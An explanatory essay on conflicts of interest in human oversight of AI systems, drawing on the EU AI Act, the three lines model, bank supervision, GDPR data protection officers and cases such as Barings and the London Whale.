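# Can the person who profits from an AI system also oversee it effectively?

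## What an AI overseer does and where profit enters

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching an AI system in use and correcting, overriding or stopping it when needed to limit harm. Governments and companies rely on it wherever AI systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical diagnosis, because testing before release never catches every problem. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the system, or to approve or halt it on behalf of a firm.

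In a hospital or a large bank, the overseer may be a salaried specialist with no other interest in the system. In many firms she is the founder, the head of the product or the chief executive, and her income depends on the system staying in use. She then has a conflict of interest, meaning that her own gain competes with a duty she has to others. Some people would take oversight away from anyone who earns money from the system, some would leave it with the person who knows the business and can act at once, and others would bring in outsiders. Choosing among these remedies requires some idea of what the overseer does, what the law demands of her, and at what point profit interferes with her work.

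### The person at the screen and the person at the top

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

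Their example is a tool that checks head scans for bleeding. A radiologist who corrects the tool's report on one patient is doing real-time oversight. A system designer who notices across many scans that the tool's accuracy is drifting, and retrains it, is doing what they call systemic oversight. A compliance officer who reads patient reports and orders retraining is doing a third kind, which enforces rules and contracts.

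All of these people work under decisions that executives made. An executive at the developer, the company that built the tool, chose to release it, and one at the hospital, which is the deployer because it uses the tool in its own work, chose to adopt it. Either executive can also halt it. That power is a form of oversight too, at a higher level than the radiologist's. When she overrides a wrong flag, the hospital loses a few minutes, but when the developer's chief executive withdraws the product, the developer loses the revenue from every customer. So the profit motive is usually strongest among the executives at the top.

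Profit also affects oversight at the lower level. Gaube and colleagues say in their definition that oversight often works within structures that have to meet economic requirements, and they allow operational efficiency as a secondary goal beside safety. A radiologist whose manager counts scans per hour has a reason to leave a doubtful flag unchecked, even if she owns no shares in any company.

### What the EU AI Act requires

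The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers (which the Act calls "providers") must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Developers may build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

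The article then lists what the system must let the overseer do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. She must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the temptation to trust it too much. She must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system in a safe state. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work.

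The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them, though it remains free to organise its own resources in doing so. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or rights, it must tell the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

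The two articles cover one level of oversight in much more detail than the other. The list in Article 14 describes the person who monitors the system. The duty to suspend falls on the deployer as a firm, and in practice on whoever runs it, but neither article names that person or sets conditions for the role.

Neither article mentions the overseer's pay, share of the profit or conflicts of interest. A founder who owns the whole company can appoint herself under Article 26 if she has the competence, training and support, and she has more authority than any other candidate. The two-person rule for biometric matches also requires only that the two people have competence, training and authority, so two employees on commission could satisfy it. Banks are a partial exception because financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules of EU financial law, including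 any separation of roles in those rules.

No firm has to comply with either article yet. Under the original timetable, every rule in the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A system on the market by its starting date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

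The amending law did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it lets the Commission limit Article 14 for some regulated products where sector law protects people equally well. This provision does not cover Article 26. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reproduces the text in its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

It is also unclear how closely authorities will check human oversight. A position paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer attended the training, but authorities would have to observe real decisions to find out whether the overseer ever presses the button in a profitable quarter.

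### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that if oversight exists to reduce risk, an overseer is effective when she is in a position to reduce it. According to the paper, this requires four things.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. She lacks this if the stop button does not work or if her workplace routinely ignores her objections. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the risk and the available remedies to choose well. She needs self-control, so that she can decide on an action and carry it through. She can lose it through exhaustion or through work too dull for anyone to stay attentive. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to the interests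 of users and others. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three together are what philosophers usually require for moral responsibility, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An owner who profits from a system, knows it is faulty, could stop it and chooses not to is therefore fully to blame for the harm, even though her oversight did nothing to prevent it.

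Profit bears most directly on the fourth condition, the overseer's intentions. Owning the company changes what an overseer wants to happen. It does not make her less able to press a button or read an error log, and may well make her better at both. Sterz and colleagues list conflicting interests among the things that can undermine an overseer's intentions. Their example is a personnel manager who must also guard against unfairness in an AI hiring tool. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, her duty as overseer conflicts with her duty to invite only the best. The two jobs create this conflict even without a bonus, and adding one would sharpen it.

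They also chart sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, such as training and time pressure, and mark which of the four conditions each one affects. Role conflict is the only factor they mark as affecting intentions alone. The chart records the judgement of a team of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, who say parts of it still need empirical research. It does not measure how large the effect of role conflict is.

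The damage can spread beyond the fourth condition. An overseer who would rather not find a fault can order fewer tests, and then she also lacks epistemic access. A firm that finds its overseer inconvenient can take away her causal power by requiring a second signature before any shutdown.

Sterz and colleagues compare the four conditions with the near-final 2024 text of the AI Act. They match the right to override and the stop button to causal power and self-control, and the duties about understanding and interpretation to epistemic access. Fitting intentions, the fourth condition, have little direct equivalent because the law regulates actions rather than motives. They reasonably see the Act's penalties as a strong incentive to comply, but those penalties apply to providers, deployers and other operators, which are mostly firms. A sole owner pays a fine on her firm with her own money, but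 if a company of ten thousand is fined, its shareholders bear most of the loss and the product head may still get her bonus.

On a more sceptical view, the overseer's motives are secondary. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), holds that empirical studies consistently find no improvement in system performance from human oversight, and that such oversight improperly places responsibility on people. He distinguishes laws that treat the overseer as a final decision-maker, as a system operator or as one input in a supply chain. In each form, he argues, the oversight requirement works as a management tool for balancing efficiency, compliance and liability.

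Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as mixed. People do approve bad outputs and override good ones, but there are also documented cases of operators catching a machine's errors. If they are right, oversight is worth trying to fix. But on Goldenfein's argument, profit enters before the overseer makes any decision, because the firm designs her job and may make her take the blame for failures she has no power to prevent.

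### Where the overseer sits in the firm

Banks and many other companies arrange such posts under a scheme called the three lines of defence. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, published it under that name in 2013. In the original wording, according to GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, management control is the first line, the risk and compliance functions that management sets up are the second, and independent assurance is the third. The IIA has since dropped "of defence" from the name and, according to its *Statements of Position*, issued a new version on 8 July 2026.

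The division of labour is much the same as before. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary by the advisory firm CRI, the first line owns and manages risk in daily work, the second provides expertise, monitoring and challenge, and the third, internal audit, provides independent and objective assurance.

In a company that sells an AI hiring tool, the first line includes the product head and the staff who run the tool. The second line includes a risk officer who can question the product head's decision to release a new version. The third includes an auditor who checks whether the risk officer asks those questions and gets answers. A founder who builds the tool, approves it and reviews complaints about it fills the first two lines by herself, and a very small firm has no third line.

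Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight over several people, but they divide it by what each person watches, while the three lines of defense model divides it by how far each person is from the business. That makes the model more useful when overseers may profit from the system. Schuett (2022) proposed it for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* and argued that it could expose gaps in risk coverage and help boards supervise management.

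His proposal rested on reasoning, not on results from companies that had tried it. The commentator in GRC Report, however, says that IIA leaders who had worked on the scheme's 2013 version told him they meant it to explain how internal audit relates to everyone else, and never intended it as a structure for firms to adopt. The lines also sometimes overlap, and IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* notes that the 2026 version calls for safeguards when a head of internal audit takes on second-line work.

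Articles 14 and 26 leave out this conflict of interest, but the EU addresses it in a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, which only a handful of developers make. The code makes executives such as the head of research or the head of product responsible for managing the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also be in charge of research or product development. A board committee or an independent body supervises, and internal audit checks the whole arrangement. Smaller firms have lighter duties. The code also lists incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking among the signs of a healthy risk culture.

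Job titles are a poor guide to any of this. A "head of AI safety" may answer to the product head, and a founder may have handed the power of shutdown to her board. Five features give a better idea of how an oversight post will work:

1. Her stake in the profit, through shares, bonuses or commission that depend on the system staying in use.
2. Who appoints her and who can dismiss her.
3. Her reporting line, meaning the person or body to whom she answers and who can reward or punish her.
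4. Her power to stop the system, and whether anyone can overrule her or simply delay her.
5. Her access to evidence: test results, complaints, logs, and the staff who know where the trouble is.

The first three make up most of what people mean by independence, which is that the overseer's pay, job and judgement don't depend on those who earn money from the system. The fourth is power over the system, and the fifth is access to information about it. An owner typically has little independence but a great deal of power and access, while an outside reviewer who visits twice a year is likely to be in the opposite position.

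### A model of the decision to stop

Some simple arithmetic shows how these features interact. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no data lie behind it.

If the overseer stops the system, the firm loses a profit of R. If the system is faulty and keeps running, it does harm H to people outside the firm. The overseer thinks the system is faulty with probability p. She receives a share a of the profit and bears a share c of the harm, through lawsuits, fines or lost reputation. She also suffers a personal loss K if she stops the system, such as a missed promotion.

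If she stops, she loses aR + K. If she lets the system run, she expects to lose p × c × H. A person who looks only to her own interest therefore stops when

p × c × H > a × R + K

which is the same as saying that p must exceed (aR + K) / (cH). For society as a whole, counting the firm's profit and the outsiders' harm in full, stopping is worthwhile once p × H exceeds R. Let R be 20,000 and H be 1,000,000. Society's threshold is then 2%.

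| Overseer | Share of profit (a) | Share of harm (c) | Personal cost (K) | Stops when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's benchmark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2% |
| Sole owner | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 10% |
| Employee, job safe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 2% |
| Employee, stopping costs her 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 52% |
| No share of profit, small share of blame | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0% (any doubt) |

The sole owner keeps all the profit and bears a fifth of the harm, perhaps because some victims never sue and bankruptcy would cancel the rest of what she owes. At a fault probability of 8%, the expected harm is 80,000 against a profit of 20,000, so the system should stop. But her share of that harm is 16,000, which is less than her profit, so she lets it run. A law that made her bear half the harm would lower her threshold for stopping the system to 4%, and full liability would lower it to 2%, without reducing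 her share of the profit. The ratio between her share of the gain and her share of the harm distorts her choice.

The employee has a hundredth of both the profit and the loss, so if her job is safe, she stops the system exactly when society would want her to. If stopping it would cost her 5,000, she waits until a fault is more likely than not. At a personal cost of 9,800 or more, she would let it run even if she were certain it was faulty. That sum is a few months' pay in many countries and far exceeds her share of the profit, which is worth 200. For an employee with a small stake, the second and third features, who can dismiss her and to whom she answers, may therefore matter far more than the first.

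The model assumes the other two features, that she can stop the system and that p is an honest estimate from decent evidence. If nobody shows her the complaints, p stays low and the system keeps running, whatever her incentives. Profit could also lower p by making the owner sincerely believe that the fault is unlikely, and the formula would then understate the problem.

The last row shows that removing the profit motive is not enough for effective oversight. An overseer who gains nothing from the system and takes some blame for its failures will stop it at any suspicion of a fault. At a fault probability of 0.1%, she gives up 20,000 of the firm's profit to avoid an expected harm of 1,000. The true loss may be larger, because R counts only the firm's profit. If customers also gain 20,000 from the system, society's threshold rises to 4%, while hers stays at zero. Her intentions also do not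 quite fit the role by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, because she gives no weight to the people the system serves.

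## The case for separating oversight from profit

Bank supervisors, data protection authorities and several writers on AI governance hold that a person who earns money from a system, or decides how a firm uses it, should not also judge whether it is safe. Accountants have long applied the same idea through segregation of duties, the rule that whoever carries out a transaction does not also check or record it. A shop that follows this rule has someone other than the cashier count the till. Most cashiers are honest, but they can still miscount, and a second person has no reason to prefer one total over another.

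*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies this reasoning to the companies that build the most advanced models. The people who test a model for dangerous capabilities during training often built it themselves. They have strong incentives to release it quickly, so they may play down a worrying result, consciously or not. Several developers have also promised to pause if their safeguards fall short of what a model's capabilities require. A pause would be very expensive, which gives the staff involved a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate.

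Schuett proposes a third line of defence, an internal audit team that answers to the board of directors instead of management. Most board members work part-time and know only what the executives tell them. The chief risk officer, the executive in charge of measuring and limiting risk, tells them how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that report. Auditors could also challenge convenient interpretations of test results and give whistleblowers a place to report concerns. Schuett would not rely on developers to do this voluntarily. He thinks they should not be able to "grade their own homework", and that regulation will eventually be necessary.

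Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines together reduce risk. Some research examines internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but passing an audit may make managers feel safer even if the risk hasn't fallen.

Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, would design oversight around distrust of the overseers, assuming that some will lack competence and some will have the wrong incentives, including commercial ones. He takes this idea from democratic theory, which holds that citizens can reasonably trust a government with elections, courts and divided powers because those institutions are designed to deal with officials who misbehave.

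Applied to AI, "institutionalised distrust" means that organisations justify their oversight with evidence and disclose how it works. Several people make decisions together, auditors rotate so that they don't become dependent on one client, and no single body gathers too much power. People harmed by a decision can challenge it. Laux writes mainly about public bodies, and he accepts that the principles can conflict, since rotation may deprive auditors of the experience they need. His approach is looser than Schuett's in that someone with a stake in the system could still help oversee it, provided that others decide with her and somebody else can review the result.

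### Barings: a trader who kept his own records

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson had joined its Singapore futures business in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He was authorised to do arbitrage, buying a contract on one exchange and selling it on another to profit from small differences in price. The bank's managers thought this carried almost no risk, because a loss on one exchange should cancel a gain on the other. Leeson also made unauthorised bets on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices, and lost money on them.

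Banks normally divide this work between traders in the front office and a separate back office that settles and records their trades. Leeson ran both offices. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), summarizing the official inquiry, explains that this allowed him to alter the number and details of his trades and put the losses in secret accounts.

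The British finance minister told Parliament that the losses exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million a year later, and had reached £827 million by the collapse (Hansard, 1995). Closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, while the group's recorded capital was about £350 million. The draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million.

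The missing control was segregation of duties. In 1994 Barings' internal auditors recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but the bank did not carry out the recommendation. Their report, quoted in The Independent, also warned that losing Leeson to a competitor would speed the erosion of the Singapore unit's profits.

Managers in London had their own reasons not to look closely at Leeson's trading. At one point his supposedly riskless arbitrage brought in more than 60% of the revenue of the bank's worldwide derivatives operations. They sent Singapore more than £300 million that they believed was for loans to clients, who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Hansard records that Gordon Brown, then the opposition's finance spokesman, told Parliament that senior executives' pay depended heavily on profits, according to the inquiry's report.

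An independent back office would have had to compare Leeson's reported trades with the exchanges' own statements, and there was time to do so. This required no special insight into Japanese markets. A separate inquiry in Singapore, reported by The Independent, concluded that timely action up until February 1995 could probably have averted the collapse.

The Barings collapse is weaker evidence about the profit motive itself. The British inquiry could not determine Leeson's motives, and it also blamed confused reporting lines and managers who did not understand the business. The case does support a narrower rule, that the person who runs an activity should not control the only record of it. A product head who launches an AI hiring tool and also decides which complaints enter the incident log breaks that rule, even if she never hides anything.

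### The London Whale: risk staff too close to the traders

JPMorgan had separate risk staff in 2012, but its chief investment office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, still lost $6.2 billion (Los Angeles Times, *Senate report slams JPMorgan for risky trades*, 2013). According to Compliance Week, traders in the unit's London office built up high-risk positions in the first quarter of 2012 using credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The positions grew so large that rivals nicknamed the trader behind them the London Whale.

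Between January and April 2012, the unit breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the investigation's findings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) gives the findings in full. The unit managed $350 billion but had no chief risk officer of its own in late 2011. Its risk committee met three times that year and did not meet again until the end of March 2012. The bank's chief risk officer learned of the trouble from the newspapers, after it had already cost $719 million.

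JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that some of the unit's risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough of the business to ask hard questions or take their concerns to the bank's central risk department. Nobody from outside the unit regularly attended its risk committee.

In January 2012 the unit exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of the loss it should exceed only on rare days. It then switched to a new model built by an analyst on the trading side. The new model produced a lower figure, which ended the breach while the traders kept adding to their positions.

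The bank had risk staff and risk limits, but the staff lacked independence from the unit and the authority to enforce those limits. Schuett lists this lack of independence among the known weaknesses of the three lines of defence, because risk staff who work too closely with profit-seekers can adopt their attitude to risk. An AI company has the same weakness if its safety reviewers sit in the product team and depend on its head for promotion.

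### What bank supervisors ask for

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, states the separation view most directly. Under its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), the chief risk officer of a large bank should have no management or financial responsibility for any business line that earns revenue. The committee's objection to dual-hatting, or holding two roles at once, extends beyond combining commercial and control roles. In principle, the chief financial officer and the head of internal audit should not serve as chief risk officer either. Regulators allow some leeway to firms too small to divide the work. Statistical studies disagree on whether an independent chief risk officer lowers a bank's risk.

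American regulators applied similar thinking to the mathematical models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses. In guidance issued in 2011, known as SR 11-7, they asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's faults and get them corrected. Effective challenge depends on reviewers' competence, influence and incentives, which correspond closely to Sterz and colleagues' epistemic access, causal power and fitting intentions. Reviewers have better incentives if they are separate from the developers and if their pay rewards good criticism.

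The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7 but kept the principle of effective challenge. Under that principle, reviewers need suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The regulators also mention misaligned incentives between developers and reviewers as a possible conflict of interest.

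In the regulators' view, however, the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on how the bank organises its risk function. A bank could cite that passage to defend using a reviewer who is close to the developers within the organisation. The guidance is also unenforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law.

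The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. It covers a large bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not a generative chatbot that advises the same borrowers. Regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). For now, each bank has to decide who challenges these systems.

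### The data protection officer

The closest legal parallel to an AI overseer is the data protection officer, whom many organisations must appoint under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The officer monitors whether their employer handles personal data lawfully and may have other duties, but Article 38(6) requires the employer to ensure that those other duties do not create a conflict of interests.

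The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). An employee of the German chipmaker X-FAB chaired its works council, which represents staff, and had also served as data protection officer since 2015. In December 2017 the company removed him as officer at the request of the regional data protection authority, arguing that he could not hold both posts. He sued and won twice in the lower courts. Germany's Federal Labour Court then asked the EU court what counts as a conflict of interest.

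The EU court held that the law does not forbid a data protection officer to hold a second post. A conflict may exist if her other duties would have her decide why and how personal data is processed, because she must review those decisions independently. National courts must judge this case by case, considering the organisation's structure and policies. The court also held that a country may make officers harder to dismiss than EU law requires, but those rules may not keep an officer in post if a conflict prevents her from working independently. Later in 2023, the Federal Labour Court ruled that the works council chairman could not also serve as data protection officer.

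For companies, the more common problem is a senior executive who also holds a second role. Matheson's *Two hats, many clashes*, a law firm's commentary on the judgment, gives the example of a chief operating officer or chief technology officer who is also the data protection officer.

Authorities had fined companies over such arrangements before the court ruled. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined a company whose officer also headed compliance, risk management and internal audit. Compliance and audit earn no revenue, but the head of any department decides how it uses personal data, so this officer would have had to review his own decisions. In 2022 Berlin's authority fined part of a retail group whose officer was also managing director of two firms that processed data on the company's behalf. He was supposed to check work he was responsible for as a manager.

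If the AI Act contained a rule like Article 38(6), a founder who decides what her hiring tool is for and how her firm uses it could not oversee it, and neither could most product heads. A radiologist who checks an AI tool's reports on her own patients probably could, because she did not choose the tool or set the terms of its use.

The test considers a person's duties but not their shares or bonuses. An employee with valuable stock options and no say over the system could pass it, while the works council chairman failed it despite having no obvious financial interest in the company's data processing. A similar rule would stop people from reviewing their own decisions, but it would need a further clause on pay to address financial interests.

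### Do separated overseers know enough, and can they act?

Critics object that an overseer outside the business will not understand the system, will hear of trouble late, and will have no power to act. Supporters can reply that rules requiring separation usually come with rules on the overseer's access and standing.

| Post | Access and expertise | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer (Basel Committee) | Any information she needs for her duties | The board or its risk committee approves her appointment, dismissal and pay, and the bank discloses her removal |
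| Data protection officer (GDPR) | Expert knowledge, resources, and access to the data and how the firm uses it | She takes no instructions on her tasks, reports to the highest level of management, and may not be punished for doing the job |
| Model reviewer (Federal Reserve) | Enough expertise for a critical and objective challenge | Standing and influence to bring about change |
| Internal auditor of an AI developer (Schuett) | Meetings, interviews and documents | She is independent of senior management and reports to the board |

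Auditors' access is harder to arrange at an AI developer than at most firms, because the most useful evidence is also the most secret. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists what auditors might see, from organisation charts and policies to staff interviews, code, logs and test results. Technical material gives the best assurance but raises the risk of leaks. The paper suggests giving different auditors different levels of access, or letting them examine sensitive material only in a secure environment. An internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists would make these levels of access easier to manage.

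Lack of expertise is the harder problem to solve. Schuett concedes that few people know both AI and internal audit, and proposes training auditors in AI and training AI specialists in auditing. He also admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence their auditors, and that an audit could delay a release by weeks or months.

At both banks, however, the checkers could see the danger. Barings' auditors identified Leeson's double role months before the collapse, and JPMorgan recorded hundreds of breaches of its limits, but nobody with the authority to act on this information did so. Both cases suggest that a lack of power undermines separation more readily than a lack of knowledge does.

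Laux shares Goldenfein's concern that overseers without power take the blame. In a 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, he cited the fatal 2018 crash of a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona. The safety driver was streaming a television show at the time. Laux did not excuse her, but he asked why the company had designed such a boring job and let her have a phone in the car.

The data protection officer is well protected from her employer but has little power over it. She advises, monitors compliance and deals with the authorities, but she cannot order the firm to stop processing data. A company that copied the post for AI would get an independent adviser. To make her an overseer as the AI Act defines the role, the company would also have to let her stop the system, and it would have to settle who, if anyone, could restart it without her consent.

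## The case for oversight by the person who runs the business

In most companies, an independent officer has little power to stop an AI system because the chief executive can order it back on the next morning. Some executives and writers on corporate governance conclude that the chief executive should oversee the system herself, because she can stop it without asking anyone, knows the business best, has no other department to blame, and loses most if it fails.

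### Warren Buffett's rule

The best-known statement of this view comes from Warren Buffett, who ran the American conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway for decades. In his February 2010 letter to shareholders, he wrote that "a CEO must not delegate risk control" because it is too important. He started and monitored all of the company's derivatives contracts himself, except some at its subsidiaries. If Berkshire ever got into trouble, he wrote, it would be his fault, not that of a risk committee or chief risk officer. He thought the board of any huge financial institution was neglecting its duty unless it held the chief executive fully responsible for risk control.

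Governance Intelligence's *Missing the target* (2010) extends Buffett's rule to companies in general. Specialists can do the calculations, but the chief executive has to approve the risks in the company's strategy, keep its combined risks within limits, and create a culture in which employees take care when nobody is watching. Risk officers can't do these things for the chief executive because they don't choose the strategy or decide what the company rewards.

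The three lines model, which supporters of separation often cite, also makes managers responsible for risk. Under the IIA's earlier position paper, first-line managers stay responsible for managing risk even where the law requires a separate risk function, and the 2026 version still makes them the owners of risk. They have this role because a board gives them money, staff and authority to pursue the company's goals, and their use of these creates much of the risk. A risk officer can say a hiring tool needs another month of testing, but the product head controls the engineers and the launch date.

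The IIA's earlier paper also describes second-line staff as never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge contribute to managers' decisions. But internal audit is independent, so a manager can own a risk without being the final judge of how well she has handled it.

Buffett's rule allows the same distinction. He objects to a chief executive handing off responsibility, which is different from letting someone else check her work. A company can hold the chief executive responsible for every failure and still appoint a checker. The EU's voluntary code similarly makes product heads responsible for risks that another executive monitors.

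Elsewhere in the letter, Buffett complains that boards considering a takeover hear only from investment bankers who want the deal to go through. He proposes that directors hire a second adviser to argue against the deal and pay her only if the deal fails. Otherwise, he warns, "Don't ask the barber whether you need a haircut." He doesn't apply this advice to his own derivatives, but a founder who judges the safety of her own product has the same conflict of interest as the bankers.

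### Authority and speed

An overseer whom others can overrule can only advise. JPMorgan's risk staff recorded hundreds of breaches of risk limits in 2012 while the traders carried on. In *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand*, Kaplan and Mikes (2016) similarly found that in many disasters they had studied, operators and decision-makers had received warning signs but failed to act on them. If the usual failure is inaction, it makes sense to give oversight to the person best able to act.

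However, some of their examples count against this conclusion, because the people involved had the authority to hold back and did not use it. Before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, decision-makers at NASA discussed ambiguous warnings and did nothing. Before the financial crisis, the chief executives of Merrill Lynch and Citigroup pushed their companies to take more risk to avoid falling behind competitors in trading profits.

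A company can also give authority to somebody else. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs unmanned space missions, lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, one because engineers mixed up metric and English units. It then hired Gentry Lee, a veteran engineer, who in effect became its chief risk officer. JPL's risk staff now help decide whether a project goes ahead, how much it spends on reducing risk, and whether to recommend a launch. At the investment bank Goldman Sachs, financial controllers, not traders, had the final say on what the traders' positions were worth.

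Such powers last only while the people at the top respect them. Lee believed that he would never have received his authority or budget without NASA's earlier failures. A founder who owns her whole company can take away an officer's veto whenever it becomes expensive, unless a contract or law prevents her. So the argument from authority still largely holds in owner-controlled firms, but it doesn't show that an owner who can stop the system will do so.

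An owner can also act faster than an independent overseer. In the earlier model, which uses invented figures, the system earns 20,000 and does 1,000,000 of harm if it is faulty. Suppose that both build up evenly over time. A sole owner who bears a fifth of the harm stops the system at once when she thinks a fault is more than 10% likely. An independent officer who counts all of the harm wants to stop it at anything above 2%, but she needs approval, which takes a tenth of the period.

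The owner does better than the slower officer when a fault is obvious, but worse when it is doubtful. At a fault probability of 50%, the owner stops the system immediately and prevents the whole loss, while the officer's delay costs 48,000. At 8%, the owner lets the system run and society can expect to lose 60,000 overall, while the officer limits the loss to 6,000.

Which sort of fault is more common will vary by system, and someone would have to collect data to find out. But a company can remove most of the officer's delay by letting her stop the system first and explain afterwards.

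### Knowledge of the business

Supporters of oversight by managers have good evidence that risk officers can be too remote to be useful. Kaplan and Mikes describe a retail bank, under the pseudonym Saxon Bank, whose new chief risk officer found his department "so independent as to be totally irrelevant". Its staff criticised the business and wrote histories of risks after the event, and he asked them where they had been at the time.

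Saxon Bank and two other banking operations in the study responded by dividing risk management between two groups. A central team stayed independent and checked compliance. Other risk managers, with long experience of the business, worked inside it and advised on risks as they changed. One of the three operations was JPMorgan's private bank, which was separate from the London Whale's unit. Risk staff who work close to the business get better information, but it is hard to get that information without also facing more pressure.

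Kaplan and Mikes attribute the success of JPL's risk staff to technical knowledge that let them challenge project engineers in their own field. Lee saw his main task as countering overconfidence in colleagues who had graduated at the top of their class and were used to being right. Although they knew their spacecraft better than anyone, he thought they still needed somebody to make them consider what could go wrong.

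A separate officer can acquire the necessary knowledge, but keeping it up to date costs money. JPL could hold formal risk reviews infrequently because a mission's main risks were clear early on and the laws of physics didn't change. At the private bank, risks could change from one trade to the next. A company that changes its AI product every week is more like the bank, and an officer who reads a quarterly report on the product will always be behind.

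The head of a large company is also unlikely to know its systems best. *The Management of Berkshire Hathaway*, published by Stanford's business school, describes local managers who ran their businesses largely without supervision. Buffett's deputy, Charlie Munger, called the arrangement "delegation just short of abdication". Buffett did know his derivatives contracts, because he had entered into them himself. The founder of a five-person firm may know her AI tool equally well, but the chief executive of a hospital group that has bought forty such tools depends on what her staff tell her.

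Kaplan and Mikes chose organisations whose risk systems had lasted at least five years and had the support of top management. Their seven cases show how risk officers can succeed but not how often they do. Kaplan and Mikes also warn that a chief risk officer with the board's formal backing may achieve little without resources and active support throughout the company.

### Who keeps paying attention

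One argument is that people pay less attention to risk once a company appoints a specialist to handle it. A product head who sees the specialist's signature on a release may stop looking for faults herself. *Missing the target* warns of companies that appoint a chief risk officer to have someone to blame, or to appear to be managing risk. When someone asks whether risks are under control, these companies point to the officer. Sociologists have reported a related effect at banks, which they call moral licensing.

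Some risk officers work in a way that makes this less likely. At Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, and at the toymaker LEGO, the officer had little formal authority and made no decisions for the business. The officer ran workshops in which managers and staff described what could go wrong and ranked the dangers. Senior managers then decided where to spend money on reducing them. Because the officer's job was to make other people pay attention to risks, having one gave them no excuse to stop. Kaplan and Mikes judge that this worked well at both companies, and they suggest that it suits firms that face many kinds of risk and don't need a technical expert to start the discussion.

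A chief executive's attention is limited too. Customers, investors and recruits compete for it, and she has no reason to think about a system that seems to work, whereas a specialist is paid to keep looking when business is good. Kaplan and Mikes observe that managers attend to risk while they remember a recent disaster and tend to lose interest in quiet periods. A former chief risk officer of Infosys, an Indian technology company, told them that the real test is whether top management backs its risk managers in good times.

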